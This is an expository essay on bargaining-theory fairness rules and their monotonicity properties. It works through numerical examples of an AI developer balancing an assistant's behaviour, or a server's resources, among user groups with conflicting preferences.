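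We can test this definition on T by making the careful behaviour worth 20 to B instead of 10 and leaving every other payoff unchanged. The feasible set becomes U, and A's utility falls from 7.14 to 5.33. The formula for the solution in the same appendix selects the same point, because it requires the ratio of the two gains to equal the ratio of the largest possible gains. The table's entry is therefore wrong under the paper's own definitions. Popular summaries also call the solution resource monotonic without stating a condition.

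Kapeller and Steinerberger's wording of individual monotonicity has a similar gap. They require that a player not lose if the most that player can get increases for every payoff the other player could have had in the old set, but they don't require the other player's best outcome to stay the same. A loses in the change from T to U, even though the most A can get does not fall at any level of B's utility that was possible in T.

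Some of A's maximums only stay the same in this example, while the wording requires an increase. If every behaviour other than the full review also becomes one percent better for both groups, the most A can get rises at every one of those levels, but A still ends up with only about 5.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore violates the axiom as they word it, though it satisfies the original one.

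Kıbrıs correctly distinguishes the axioms. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates strong monotonicity, which requires that no group ever lose when the feasible set grows, because the solution depends on the ideal point.

No rule can satisfy strong monotonicity together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. A strongly monotonic rule also satisfies restricted monotonicity, so if it satisfied the other three axioms, it would have to be the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which violates strong monotonicity in U. Requiring only weak Pareto optimality would not help, because the proof still works. A rule that protects groups from every such loss must therefore give up symmetry, depend on the units of utility, or leave unused an improvement that both groups would welcome.

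Giving up symmetry permits some unattractive rules. Kıbrıs describes a dictatorial rule that gives one party the most it can get while everyone else stays at the disagreement point. If A is the dictator, the rule chooses (10, 0) in S, T and U. The rule is scale invariant, and B never loses because it always gets 0. The egalitarian solution keeps symmetry but gives up scale invariance, so its choice depends on the units.

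## What does the egalitarian solution guarantee, and what does it cost?

A loses in U under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because the ratio between the groups' gains changes. The egalitarian solution keeps that ratio at one to one whatever the best outcomes are. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it gives each group 6.67 in S and 7.14 in T. In U, the utilities are equal when 20 − 1.75*x* = *x*, so each group gets 80/11, or about 7.27. The developer would use the full review in one conversation out of eleven and the old compromise in the rest.

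So under the egalitarian solution, A gains slightly from an ability that lowers its utility by 0.54 units under the Nash solution and 1.81 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. B's best outcome doubles, but its utility rises by only 0.13, to 36 percent of that best outcome. With two groups, the other two solutions guarantee each group at least half of its best outcome.

Nobody can lose because the old outcome remains available. If both groups could gain 7.14 before, they can still both gain 7.14 in any larger set, so the largest equal gain cannot fall. This is strong monotonicity. For a fixed disagreement point and every group *i*,

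$$\text{if } S\subseteq S',\ \text{ then } f_i(S)\le f_i(S')$$

### Kalai's theorem

For two parties, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance and strong monotonicity. Kıbrıs proves this version of a theorem that goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Translation invariance means that if we add a number to all of a group's utilities, including its disagreement utility, the group's result rises by that number and nothing else changes. This condition is weaker than scale invariance, which also covers multiplication, and it lets us set the disagreement point to zero.

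Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must choose (7.27, 7.27) in the square with corners at (0, 0), (7.27, 0), (7.27, 7.27) and (0, 7.27). The square stays the same if A and B swap places, so symmetry requires equal utilities. Weak Pareto optimality rules out every equal outcome below the top corner, because both groups could gain at once. The square lies inside U, so by strong monotonicity each group gets at least 7.27 in U. No outcome in U gives one group more than 7.27 without giving the other less, so the rule must choose (7.27, 7.27) there too.

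This works whenever the equal-gains outcome is Pareto optimal, but sometimes it is only weakly Pareto optimal. Let V be a rectangle whose top-right corner is (1, 0.1), so a single behaviour gives both groups their best outcome. The largest equal gain is 0.1, although A could have 1 without reducing B's gain. Maximising the smaller gain leaves a tie between (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.1), and the egalitarian solution is (0.1, 0.1). The square shows only that each group gets at least 0.1, so it doesn't by itself rule out another rule that satisfies the axioms and gives A the full 1.

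It can't, because if we add a behaviour worth (0.2, 0.2) to V, the new outcome is Pareto optimal, so the rule must choose it by the first part of the proof. A then falls from 1 to 0.2, which violates strong monotonicity. If the rule gave A any other amount above 0.1, a smaller improvement for both groups would lead to the same contradiction. So the rule must choose (0.1, 0.1) from V.

The proof also requires the square to lie inside the feasible set, so the developer must be able to withhold a benefit from one group without affecting the other, as in S, T and U. Suppose instead that the developer has only one behaviour, worth (10, 5), and can only mix it with the no-agreement outcome, (0, 0). Every mixture gives A twice as much as B, so a rule that requires equal gains would have to choose (0, 0). Kıbrıs notes that when benefits can't be withheld separately, the egalitarian solution can violate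 even weak Pareto optimality.

Equal gains can also be derived without assuming strong monotonicity. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) derives them from four conditions, which include weak Pareto optimality, a condition on sequences of bargaining problems, and a requirement that both parties gain. In that result, the gains are equal on some pair of utility scales, which need only preserve each party's ranking of outcomes.

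### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds whenever the feasible set grows without losing any of its existing outcomes. If the developer added the full review to T but retired the old compromise, both groups would fall from 7.14 to 6.67, even though B's best outcome would double.

It also assumes the disagreement point stays fixed. Suppose better AI improves the sources B can find without the assistant, so B's fallback rises from 0 to 2 as T grows to U. Equal gains now mean that B's utility exceeds A's by 2, which gives A 6.55 and B 8.55. A loses, although every outcome in T is still available.

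Raising both fallbacks equally, from (0, 0) to (3, 3), would not change the outcome, because equal gains from either point lead to the same result. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) presents this as an advantage. If nobody knows whether a new ability will arrive, the parties can agree on a better fallback for the meantime without affecting the final outcome in either case.

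The developer has to know the fallbacks too. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers two parties who divide a surplus when each knows only its own fallback. If they divide the gains equally, a party with a better fallback must end up with more. But if every combination of fallbacks is possible, an efficient procedure cannot make a party's expected payoff depend on its fallback, so no procedure can be both efficient and egalitarian.

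### Whose units count?

Suppose we measure B's utility in S in units half as large. The old compromise becomes (8, 12) and the careful behaviour becomes (0, 20). The egalitarian solution now gives A and B 8.57 each, on the segment between (8, 12) and (10, 0). In the old units, A gets 8.57 and B gets 4.29, whereas both got 6.67 before, even though neither the preferences nor the behaviours have changed.

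In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union. Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's preferences moves the egalitarian tariff from one half to two thirds of the maximum. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at one half.

A group therefore has a reason to understate its gains. If B convinces the developer that every behaviour is worth half its true value to B, B gets 8 in the original units and A gets 4. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B would do better to exaggerate the value of its favourite behaviour.

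Money is one possible common scale. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) associates Kalai's approach with utilities that represent willingness to pay. But if B would pay twice as much for every behaviour as the developer first thought, the egalitarian rule moves the outcome towards A, just as it does when B's units shrink. Scale invariance rules this out. Rachmilevitch interprets scale invariance as a principle of justice, under which one party's share should not depend on how much the other is willing to pay, so that neither can take unfair advantage of a partner whose willingness to pay happens to be low. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a richer group's gains may look larger than they are.

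Another option is to make every group's utility run from zero to one. Marcus Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* does this for a different rule, which maximises the sum of utilities. If zero is the disagreement point and one is the group's best outcome, equal gains on this scale are equal fractions of each group's best possible gain, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the developer recalculates the scale when the full review arrives, A falls to 5.33 again.

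The scale can be set this way once, but it must then stay fixed. In S, each side's best outcome is worth 10, and these units work as long as nobody rescales B's units when its best outcome rises to 20. Peters (1992), in *Monotonicity properties*, points out that strong monotonicity makes sense only if each person's scale stays the same across problems.

The comparison between groups' utilities might also come from the bargaining itself. According to Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, utility differences become comparable because bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". One way to make this precise is to choose units in which the outcome with equal gains also has the largest total. For two groups, that outcome is the Nash solution. These units change with the feasible set, so a group can again lose when AI becomes more capable.

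Corners raise a further difficulty, because the boundary does not determine a single exchange rate there. At (8, 6) in S, giving A one more unit takes three from B, but taking one from A gives B only half a unit. Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, suggests that in such cases the comparison between A's and B's gains has to come from outside the bargaining problem. For an AI developer, this means that somebody must decide how much a unit of A's gain counts against a unit of B's, and the groups have opposite interests in the answer.

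### Other fixed weights

Equal gains are not essential to the guarantee. A proportional solution divides the gains in some other fixed ratio and makes them as large as possible. As Samet explains, this is the egalitarian solution in different units, so disagreement about the weights and disagreement about the units are the same dispute. If B always gets twice as much as A, the choices from the three sets are:

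| Feasible set | Egalitarian | B gets twice A's gain | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (6.67, 6.67) | (4, 8) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| T | (7.14, 7.14) | (5, 10) | (7.14, 7.14) |
| U | (7.27, 7.27) | (5.33, 10.67) | (5.33, 10.67) |

Nobody loses in either of the first two columns. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution matches the first column in S and T but the second in U. The change of weights causes A's loss, since A would also have gained if the weights had favoured B from the start.

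Proportional solutions can be justified without assuming strong monotonicity. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, restates a theorem by Kalai in a form due to Roth. Its two main axioms are Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives and a version of individual monotonicity. The other three require that every group gain something, that multiplying all utilities by the same factor multiply the outcome by that factor, and that small changes in the feasible set change the outcome only slightly. Only proportional solutions satisfy all five. So anyone who accepts the distinctive axioms of both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, along with the three milder conditions, must choose a proportional solution over either of them, and proportional solutions fully protect groups from loss.

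Monotonicity also encourages cooperation, because a player who might lose when cooperation creates new options has a reason to hold back. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) extended egalitarian solutions, including weighted ones, to games in which smaller coalitions can also make agreements. They found that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation when self-interested players control how much they cooperate.

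### When the rule leaves a gain unused

In V, the egalitarian solution gives A 0.1 when A could have 1 without B getting less. The developer would have to deliberately make the assistant worse for A to carry this out. Changing the weights would fix the problem in V but create it in other cases, because no rule can be both strongly monotonic and fully Pareto optimal, even with two groups.

To prove this, let W be the mirror image of V, with (0.1, 1) as its best outcome for both groups. Full Pareto optimality requires the rule to choose (1, 0.1) from V and (0.1, 1) from W. Take the set that contains V, W and all their mixtures. Strong monotonicity requires that A get at least as much from this set as from V, and B at least as much as from W, so each must get at least 1. But the two utilities in this set never total more than 1.1, so (1, 1) is not feasible.

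The proof does not use symmetry or any comparison of units, so it also applies to rules that treat A and B unequally. Serial dictatorship, for example, gives A as much as possible, and then gives B as much as possible without reducing what A gets. Kıbrıs lists this rule as strongly monotonic, but this must be a mistake, because the rule is fully Pareto optimal. Under it, B gets 1 from W but only 0.1 from the combined set.

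The conflict disappears if it is always possible to shift a little utility from one group to another. Economists call feasible sets with this property strictly comprehensive. Carvalho describes them geometrically as sets whose boundary is never parallel to an axis, and gives the example of bargaining over a good that everyone always wants more of. On these sets, every weakly Pareto optimal outcome is fully Pareto optimal, so no group can do better than under the egalitarian solution without making another worse off.

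AI behaviours don't necessarily work like a divisible good. The boundary of T has a level stretch because B values the careful behaviour and the short sourced answer equally. The egalitarian solution wastes nothing in T only because the equal-gains outcome lies on a sloping part of that boundary.

The loss to A can be large even when the boundary slopes slightly. Suppose we add two behaviours to V, worth (0, 0.11) and (1.1, 0), so that no part of the boundary is level or vertical. The egalitarian solution then gives each group about 0.109, and this outcome is fully Pareto optimal. But A could have 1 if B gave up about 0.009, so A forgoes a hundred times as much as B gains. Anyone who trusts the common units enough to equalise gains in them should also take this comparison seriously.

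### Giving away what is left over

One remedy is the lexicographic egalitarian solution, which some economists call leximin (Thomson 2022, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*). It starts from the largest equal gain and then raises any group that can gain without another losing. With two groups, at most one can gain in this second step. The solution chooses (1, 0.1) from V. It is always fully Pareto optimal, so it cannot be strongly monotonic.

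Under the egalitarian solution, a group can lose most of its gain. If the developer adds a behaviour worth (0.11, 0.11) to V, the largest equal gain rises to 0.11, and A can no longer get more without B getting less. A's gain falls from 1 to 0.11, a loss of 89 percent, while B's rises by 0.01. Under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with two groups, neither can lose more than half of its gain.

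A behaviour worth (0.1001, 0.1001) would hurt A slightly more, although it hardly changes the feasible set. Rachmilevitch uses this rule to show what can happen without continuity, the requirement that small changes in the set have small effects. The rule also lacks what Kalai called step-by-step negotiation, which lets parties settle a smaller problem first and use the result as the fallback for a larger one.

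Each group still always gets at least the largest equal gain, which never falls, so it can lose only the extra it received on top. In S, T and U there is no extra to lose. *Lexicographic monotone path solutions* (1989) studies asymmetric versions of the rule and uses an axiom that requires monotonicity only when the agreement is an interior Pareto optimal point. With two groups, this axiom never covers an outcome with an extra, because such an outcome lies at an end of the Pareto optimal boundary.

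With two groups, A gains more than B only if B already has its best outcome. If AI becomes more capable but B's best outcome stays the same, the largest equal gain cannot rise, and A keeps at least what it had. The lexicographic version therefore satisfies individual monotonicity for two groups, which gives A the same protection as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

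## Do the guarantees survive with three or more groups?

With two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fully Pareto optimal, and nobody loses when AI becomes more capable as long as every group's best outcome stays the same. No rule has both properties with three or more groups, and a general-purpose assistant has many more than two groups of users.

Suppose a third group, C, uses the assistant only for programming and doesn't care how it answers medical questions. A still wants quick medical answers and B still wants careful ones. For simplicity, we measure each group's utility as a fraction of its best outcome and assume that the only compromise between quick and careful answers is a mix of the two. The developer can build two behaviours, named after the groups they suit. AC gives quick medical answers and is worth (1, 0, 1) to A, B and C. BC gives careful ones and is worth (0, 1,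 1).

A later version can adapt its medical answers to give both A and B their best outcome, but this uses up the computing power C needs for programming. This behaviour, AB, is worth (1, 1, 0) to A, B and C. Each group's best outcome is still worth 1, so restricted monotonicity requires that no group lose.

### Why no efficient rule can protect everyone

When only AC and BC are available, C can get its full utility of 1 in every mixture of them. If C got less, it could gain without A or B losing anything, so a fully Pareto optimal rule must give C exactly 1. Adding AB puts all three groups in the same position. Their utilities can total at most 2, because each behaviour is worth 2 in total. A rule that is also symmetric must therefore choose (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which lowers C's utility from 1 to 2/3.

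This is essentially Roth's 1979 proof, which relies on symmetry. *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2015) shows that, for three or more parties, no rule satisfies both full Pareto optimality and restricted monotonicity, whether or not it is symmetric. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by treating groups unequally, for instance by favouring the larger ones.

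Four feasible sets are enough to prove this. Each contains all mixtures of the listed behaviours and every outcome that gives some groups less and no group more, so the developer can always withhold a benefit from one group.

| Behaviours available | Worth to (A, B, C) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AC and BC | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Full Pareto optimality gives C 1 |
| AB and AC | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | Full Pareto optimality gives A 1 |
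| AB and BC | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Full Pareto optimality gives B 1 |
| AB, AC and BC | All three | Utilities total at most 2 |

The set with all three behaviours contains each of the other three sets, and every group's best outcome is 1 in all four sets. C gets 1 when only AC and BC are available, so if no group may lose when a behaviour is added, C must still get 1 when AB is also available. By the same reasoning, A and B must each get 1, so the rule would have to choose (1, 1, 1), which totals 3 and is not feasible.

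Which group loses depends on the rule. Suppose the developer gives C as much as possible, then A, then B. C never loses under this rule, but B can. When only AB and BC are available, the developer chooses BC and B gets 1. Adding AC moves the choice to (1, 0, 1), which leaves B with 0.

Since the utilities total at most 2, at least one group ends up with 2/3 or less. Under any fully Pareto optimal rule, some group therefore loses at least a third of its gain in one of these cases. With more groups the loss can be much larger. For example, there might be *n* groups and a behaviour for every pair of them, worth 1 to both and 0 to everyone else. If the developer can at first build only the behaviours that benefit one particular group and a partner, that group must get 1. When the behaviours for all the other pairs become available too, the utilities still total at most 2, so at least one group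 gets 2/*n* or less. With a hundred groups, any fully Pareto optimal rule must therefore in some case leave a group with 2 percent or less of the best outcome it had before, even though nobody's best outcome has changed.

The problem doesn't arise with two groups. If every efficient outcome gives B its best, there is only one efficient outcome, and it gives A its best too, so the two aren't in conflict. With three groups, A and B can be in conflict while C gets its best, and a new ability can then settle that conflict in a way that leaves C worse off.

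### What the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution wastes

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies restricted monotonicity for any number of groups, so with three or more it can't always be fully Pareto optimal. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give an example with AB, AC and three further behaviours, each worth 1 to a single group and nothing to the others. The solution gives every group 1/2. A could have 1 without costing B or C anything, so (1, 1/2, 1/2) is better. (Their text names the third agent as the one who can always have 1, but their numbers show that it is the first.)

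The developer could produce the equal outcome by using AC in half of conversations and the behaviour worth (0, 1, 0) in the other half. Using AB in that other half would be just as good for B and better for A, but the developer would have to avoid it to keep the outcome equal.

In the programming example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives everyone 1/2 when only AC and BC are available. The developer would make the assistant useless for programming half the time because A and B disagree about medical answers. If there were a hundred groups and only A and B had a conflict, the rule would also give each of the other ninety-eight only half of its best outcome.

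When AB arrives, the choice moves from (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) and everyone gains. C avoids a loss because this rule never gave it the extra half that an efficient rule would have.

Like the egalitarian solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can waste all the benefits if the developer can't withhold them from each group separately. Roth pointed out that if the only options are AC, BC, no agreement and mixtures of these, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the disagreement point, because C always gets as much as A and B together.

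When benefits can be withheld, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution remains weakly Pareto optimal. If the set of possible outcomes grows but no group's best outcome changes, either all groups gain or the choice stays the same. García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2019), in *Stagnation proofness in n-agent bargaining problems*, call this restricted strong monotonicity and interpret it as full solidarity. They also warn that some rules can get stuck. Suppose A's best possible gain is 1 and the other two groups' is 10, in the units that the egalitarian solution compares. Once that solution reaches (1, 1, 1), no new ability can improve the outcome for B or C unless it raises A's best outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not get stuck because it equalises the fraction of its best possible gain that each group receives, and these fractions can all rise until every group has its best outcome.

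### Imai's repair and its weaker promise

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, studied a version of the lexicographic egalitarian solution that compares fractions instead of gains. With many groups, handing out what is left over can take several rounds. *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) describes the procedure, which raises every group's fraction at the same rate until some group can go no further, fixes the fractions of all groups that are stuck, and continues with the rest until nobody can gain.

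| Behaviours available | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Imai's lexicographic solution |
|---|---|---|
| AC and BC | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1) |
| AB and AC | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1/2, 1/2) |
| AB and BC | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1, 1/2) |
| AB, AC and BC | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

The rule is always fully Pareto optimal, and with two groups it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Imai proved that it is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and two further axioms. One is a weak form of independence, under which removing options that were not chosen leaves the choice unchanged if the ideal point also stays the same. The other is a weak form of individual monotonicity. Write *S*₋ᵢ for all the combinations of utilities that the groups other than *i* can jointly have in S. In Driesen's statement, the axiom requires that:

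$$\text{if } S\subseteq S'\ \text{ and }\ S_{-i}=S'_{-i},\ \text{ then } f_i(S)\le f_i(S')$$

With two groups, *S*₋ᵢ is the range of utilities the other group can have, so the condition holds whenever that group's best outcome stays the same. With three groups, the condition is much harder to meet. AB does not change the best outcome of A or B, but it lets them both have their best outcomes at once, whereas before their utilities could total at most 1. The axiom therefore no longer covers C, whose utility falls from 1 to 2/3.

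C does keep its protection if a new ability makes the assistant better at programming and leaves A and B with the same possibilities. According to Driesen, the axiom also means that no bargainer can gain by destroying its own utility. For example, C could not get a better deal by making the assistant less useful to C.

As under the lexicographic egalitarian solution, the loss can be out of proportion to the new ability. Suppose the developer has AC and BC and adds, instead of AB, a behaviour worth (0.505, 0.505, 0). This is useless to C and only slightly better for A and B, who could already have 0.5 each. But it lets the smallest fraction be slightly larger, so the choice moves from (0.5, 0.5, 1) to about (0.5025, 0.5025, 0.5025). C loses almost half of its gain so that A and B can each have half a percent more. The Nash solution would have stayed at (0.5, 0.5, 1), though it would also have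 moved to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) if the developer had added AB.

If ninety-nine groups replaced A and B and had to share a total of 1, a similarly small improvement for all of them could take C from 1 to barely more than 1/99. That is close to the floor of 1/*n*, which Imai's rule also guarantees.

### Do outcomes that nobody would accept matter?

A group's protection can also depend on behaviours that would leave it worse off than no agreement. Suppose that, besides AC and BC, the developer can already build a behaviour worth (1, 1, −1) to A, B and C. C would reject this behaviour on its own, but a mixture of all three can give every group 0.6, and the lexicographic rule selects that mixture.

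Next we add AB. If we count only outcomes that leave every group at or above its fallback, A and B can now have their best outcomes together for the first time, so the monotonicity condition fails and C has no guarantee. If we count every feasible outcome, A and B could already do so before we added AB, so the condition holds and C must get at least 0.6. C gets 2/3, because the choice moves to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

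Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, found that individual monotonicity is much stronger when all feasible outcomes count. Only the leximin solution then satisfies it along with Pareto efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that outcomes below someone's fallback not affect the choice. These axioms don't include scale invariance, and Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, groups Chen's work with research on lexicographic versions of the egalitarian solution. A developer who relied on Chen's theorem would therefore again need common units for everyone's gains.

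### Losers or waste

With many groups, any rule that covers all cases will sometimes make a group lose or sometimes leave unused an improvement that would hurt no group. As with two groups, this dilemma disappears if a little utility can always be shifted from one group to another. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, notes that the egalitarian and leximin solutions then coincide, as do the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Imai's version of it.

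But even a fully Pareto optimal outcome can take far more from one group than it gives the others. If the available behaviours are AC, BC and one worth 0.505 to A, 0.505 to B and 0 to C, then C gets only about half of its best outcome under either of these last two rules, though A and B would have to give up very little for C to get all of it.

It is also unclear whether C should want the stronger guarantee. Imai's procedure starts from the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and only adds to it, so no group ever does worse under his rule than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with the same options. When AB arrives, C ends up with 2/3 under both rules. It loses under Imai's rule only because it had 1 beforehand, compared with 1/2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

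C could still have a reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if it had come to rely on the assistant, for instance by building its work around a level of service that it later loses. The choice of rule also affects whether C supports development. All three groups would welcome AB under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but C would want the developer never to build it under Imai's rule.

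## Does it help if the growth comes from more resources or better technology?

So far the feasible set could grow in any way. An AI developer's options usually grow for a particular reason, such as more computing power or a better method, and this limits the shape of the new set, so some of the losses in the earlier examples might never occur in practice. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the losses disappear if the developer divides a single resource with diminishing returns between two groups, but they can return if there are two resources.

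### A server with two users

In an example from Hervé Moulin's textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*, Alice and Bob share a server. Each of Alice's tasks needs 1 unit of memory and 2 units of processing power, and each of Bob's needs 2 units of memory and 1 of processing power. Utility is the number of tasks a person completes, and parts of tasks count. If the server has 12 units of each resource, Alice can complete *x* tasks and Bob *y* as long as

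$$x+2y\le 12\ \text{(memory)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x+y\le 12\ \text{(processing)}$$

Both resources run out at (4, 4). All three solutions choose this outcome, and the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total number of tasks, does too.

Now the owner adds 12 units of processing power. The second limit rises to 24, so memory is the only binding constraint. The feasible set becomes a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 6).

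| Rule | 12 memory, 12 processing | 12 memory, 24 processing | 24 memory, 24 processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (8, 8) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (8, 8) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (8, 8) |
| Utilitarian | (4, 4) | (12, 0) | (8, 8) |

Bob loses a quarter of his tasks under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, although the server has more processing power and no less memory. Before the upgrade, Alice could run one more task only if Bob gave up two, because she needed processing power that he was using. After it, he would have to give up only half a task, because she needs only his memory. If they start with four tasks each, that trade is a 25 percent gain for Alice and a 12.5 percent loss for Bob, so the Nash solution shifts towards Alice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also shifts towards her, because the most tasks she could run doubles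 from 6 to 12 while Bob's maximum stays at 6.

The egalitarian solution leaves all the new processing power idle. This is still Pareto optimal, because Alice could use it only with memory that Bob needs.

If the owner doubles both resources, every feasible outcome doubles and nobody loses. The harm comes from growth that makes one resource plentiful and leaves the other scarce.

### How computing clusters divide their resources

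*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for sharing computing clusters among users with different needs. Distributed systems have widely adopted it, according to *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025). A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most, measured as a share of the total supply. The rule gives every user the same share of its dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

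Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for this share. Write *d*ᵢᵣ for user *i*'s need for resource *r*, as a proportion of the supply, divided by the same figure for the user's dominant resource. The share is then

$$x=\frac{1}{\max_r\sum_i d_{ir}}$$

On the original server, Alice's dominant resource is processing power and Bob's is memory. The values of *d* for each resource add up to 1 + 1/2, so *x* is 2/3 and each user completes 4 tasks. After the upgrade, Alice needs equal proportions of the two supplies, so both her values are 1, while Bob's are 1 for memory and 1/4 for processing power. Memory now has the larger sum, 2, so *x* falls to 1/2. Each user gets 6 of the 12 units of memory, which lets Alice complete 6 tasks and Bob 3.

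Dominant Resource Fairness therefore has the same defect as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, for the same reason. A user with the whole cluster to itself could run tasks only until its dominant resource ran out, so its share of that resource equals the fraction it gets of its best outcome. Ghodsi and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, that their rule lacks resource monotonicity, as do the two alternatives they compare it with.

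### One resource or several

In *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, Chun and Thomson (1988) asked when everyone gains from a larger supply of goods. They found that with two people and one good, nobody loses under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With two or more goods, someone can lose under either solution. Under the Perles–Maschler solution, another bargaining rule, someone can lose even with one good.

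When there is only one good, the explanation relies on diminishing returns, meaning each further unit adds less utility than the one before. The Nash solution divides the good so that a little more of it would raise either person's utility by the same percentage. Suppose the supply grows but A gets less, so B gets more. A little more of the good would now raise A's utility by a larger percentage than B's, so the Nash solution would give some back to A.

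The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rules out a loss in a different way, by requiring A and B to receive equal fractions of their best outcomes. If A's amount fell, B would receive more than the entire increase in supply. With diminishing returns, this would raise B's utility by at least as much as the larger supply raises B's best outcome, so B's fraction could not fall. A's fraction would fall, so the two fractions could not remain equal.

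The assumption of diminishing returns may not hold for AI, because some abilities may appear only above a certain amount of computing power. Suppose A's first unit of computing power is worth 1 and A has no use for more. B's first unit is also worth 1, its second adds nothing, and its third adds 9 by making a full review of the evidence possible. A fraction of any unit adds the same fraction of that unit's value. With two units available, each group gets 1. With three, B can benefit from the extra unit only by also taking some of A's. The Nash solution gives A 0.56 and B 5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 0.53 and B 5.26. Under both, A loses almost half of its utility, even though there is only one resource.

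The result for one good also applies only to things that people divide. It covers computing time, because time spent on A's questions is not available for B's, but not the tone of a shared assistant, which is the same for both groups. So the result does not protect A in the move from S to T, where the developer chose a shared mixture of behaviours.

### The price of a guaranteed share

*Can everyone benefit from growth?* (Moulin and Thomson, 1988) showed that, with several resources, no efficient rule can both protect everyone from losing when resources grow and guarantee each person at least what an equal division would give them. We can prove this with the server.

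With 12 units of memory and 24 of processing power, half of each resource would let Alice complete 6 tasks and Bob 3. Together these tasks use all the memory, so a rule with the guarantee must choose (6, 3). With 24 units of memory and 12 of processing power, it must choose (3, 6) by the same reasoning.

The original server could grow into either of these. If nobody may lose when the owner adds processing power, Bob can have at most 3 tasks on the original server. If nobody may lose when the owner adds memory instead, Alice can also have at most 3. The most the rule can give them is therefore (3, 3), which leaves a quarter of the original server idle. They could each complete 4 tasks, so the rule is not efficient.

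On this server, half the resources give each person half of their best outcome, which is the floor that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions provide for two groups. A lower floor would not solve the general problem. Thomson (2007) reports in *Fair Allocation Rules* that the conflict remains even if the rule guarantees each person only what they would get from some tiny fixed percentage of the resources, or if the only fairness requirement is that nobody receive more of every good than somebody else.

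This is a reason not to insist on monotonicity. The egalitarian solution is monotonic, but it gives Alice only 4 tasks on the upgraded server, although she could complete 6 with half of it. Always dividing everything equally, without trade, would also be monotonic, but it would leave part of the original server idle. Protecting Bob therefore means either giving Alice less than her fair share or completing fewer tasks than the server allows.

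Even people who value monotonicity highly sometimes accept this argument. In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) call resource monotonicity a compelling principle. But they favour the rule behind Dominant Resource Fairness, which is not monotonic, when people need resources in fixed proportions, as Alice and Bob do. One reason is that nobody can gain by misreporting their needs under this rule.

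Bogomolnaia and Moulin found that when goods can replace one another, a rule can satisfy monotonicity and also guarantee a fair share. They studied additive utilities, where the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its parts. The competitive rule gives everyone an equal budget and finds prices at which demand matches supply. With additive utilities, it chooses the Nash solution, guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal division, and never leaves anyone worse off when there is more to share.

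Their other rule equalises the fraction each person gets of their best outcome, as far as efficiency allows, so it corresponds to Imai's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their example, three people share three goods. Each values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1, so each takes their favourite and gets 60 percent of their best outcome. Then a fourth good arrives that is worth 4 to the second and third person and nothing to the first. The competitive rule splits it between the two who want it and leaves the first person at 60 percent. But the new good also raises the other two's best outcomes, so their fractions fall to about 55.6 percent. To equalise the fractions, the second rule gives them some of the first person's favourite good. All three end up at about 55.9 percent, so the new good makes the first person worse off.

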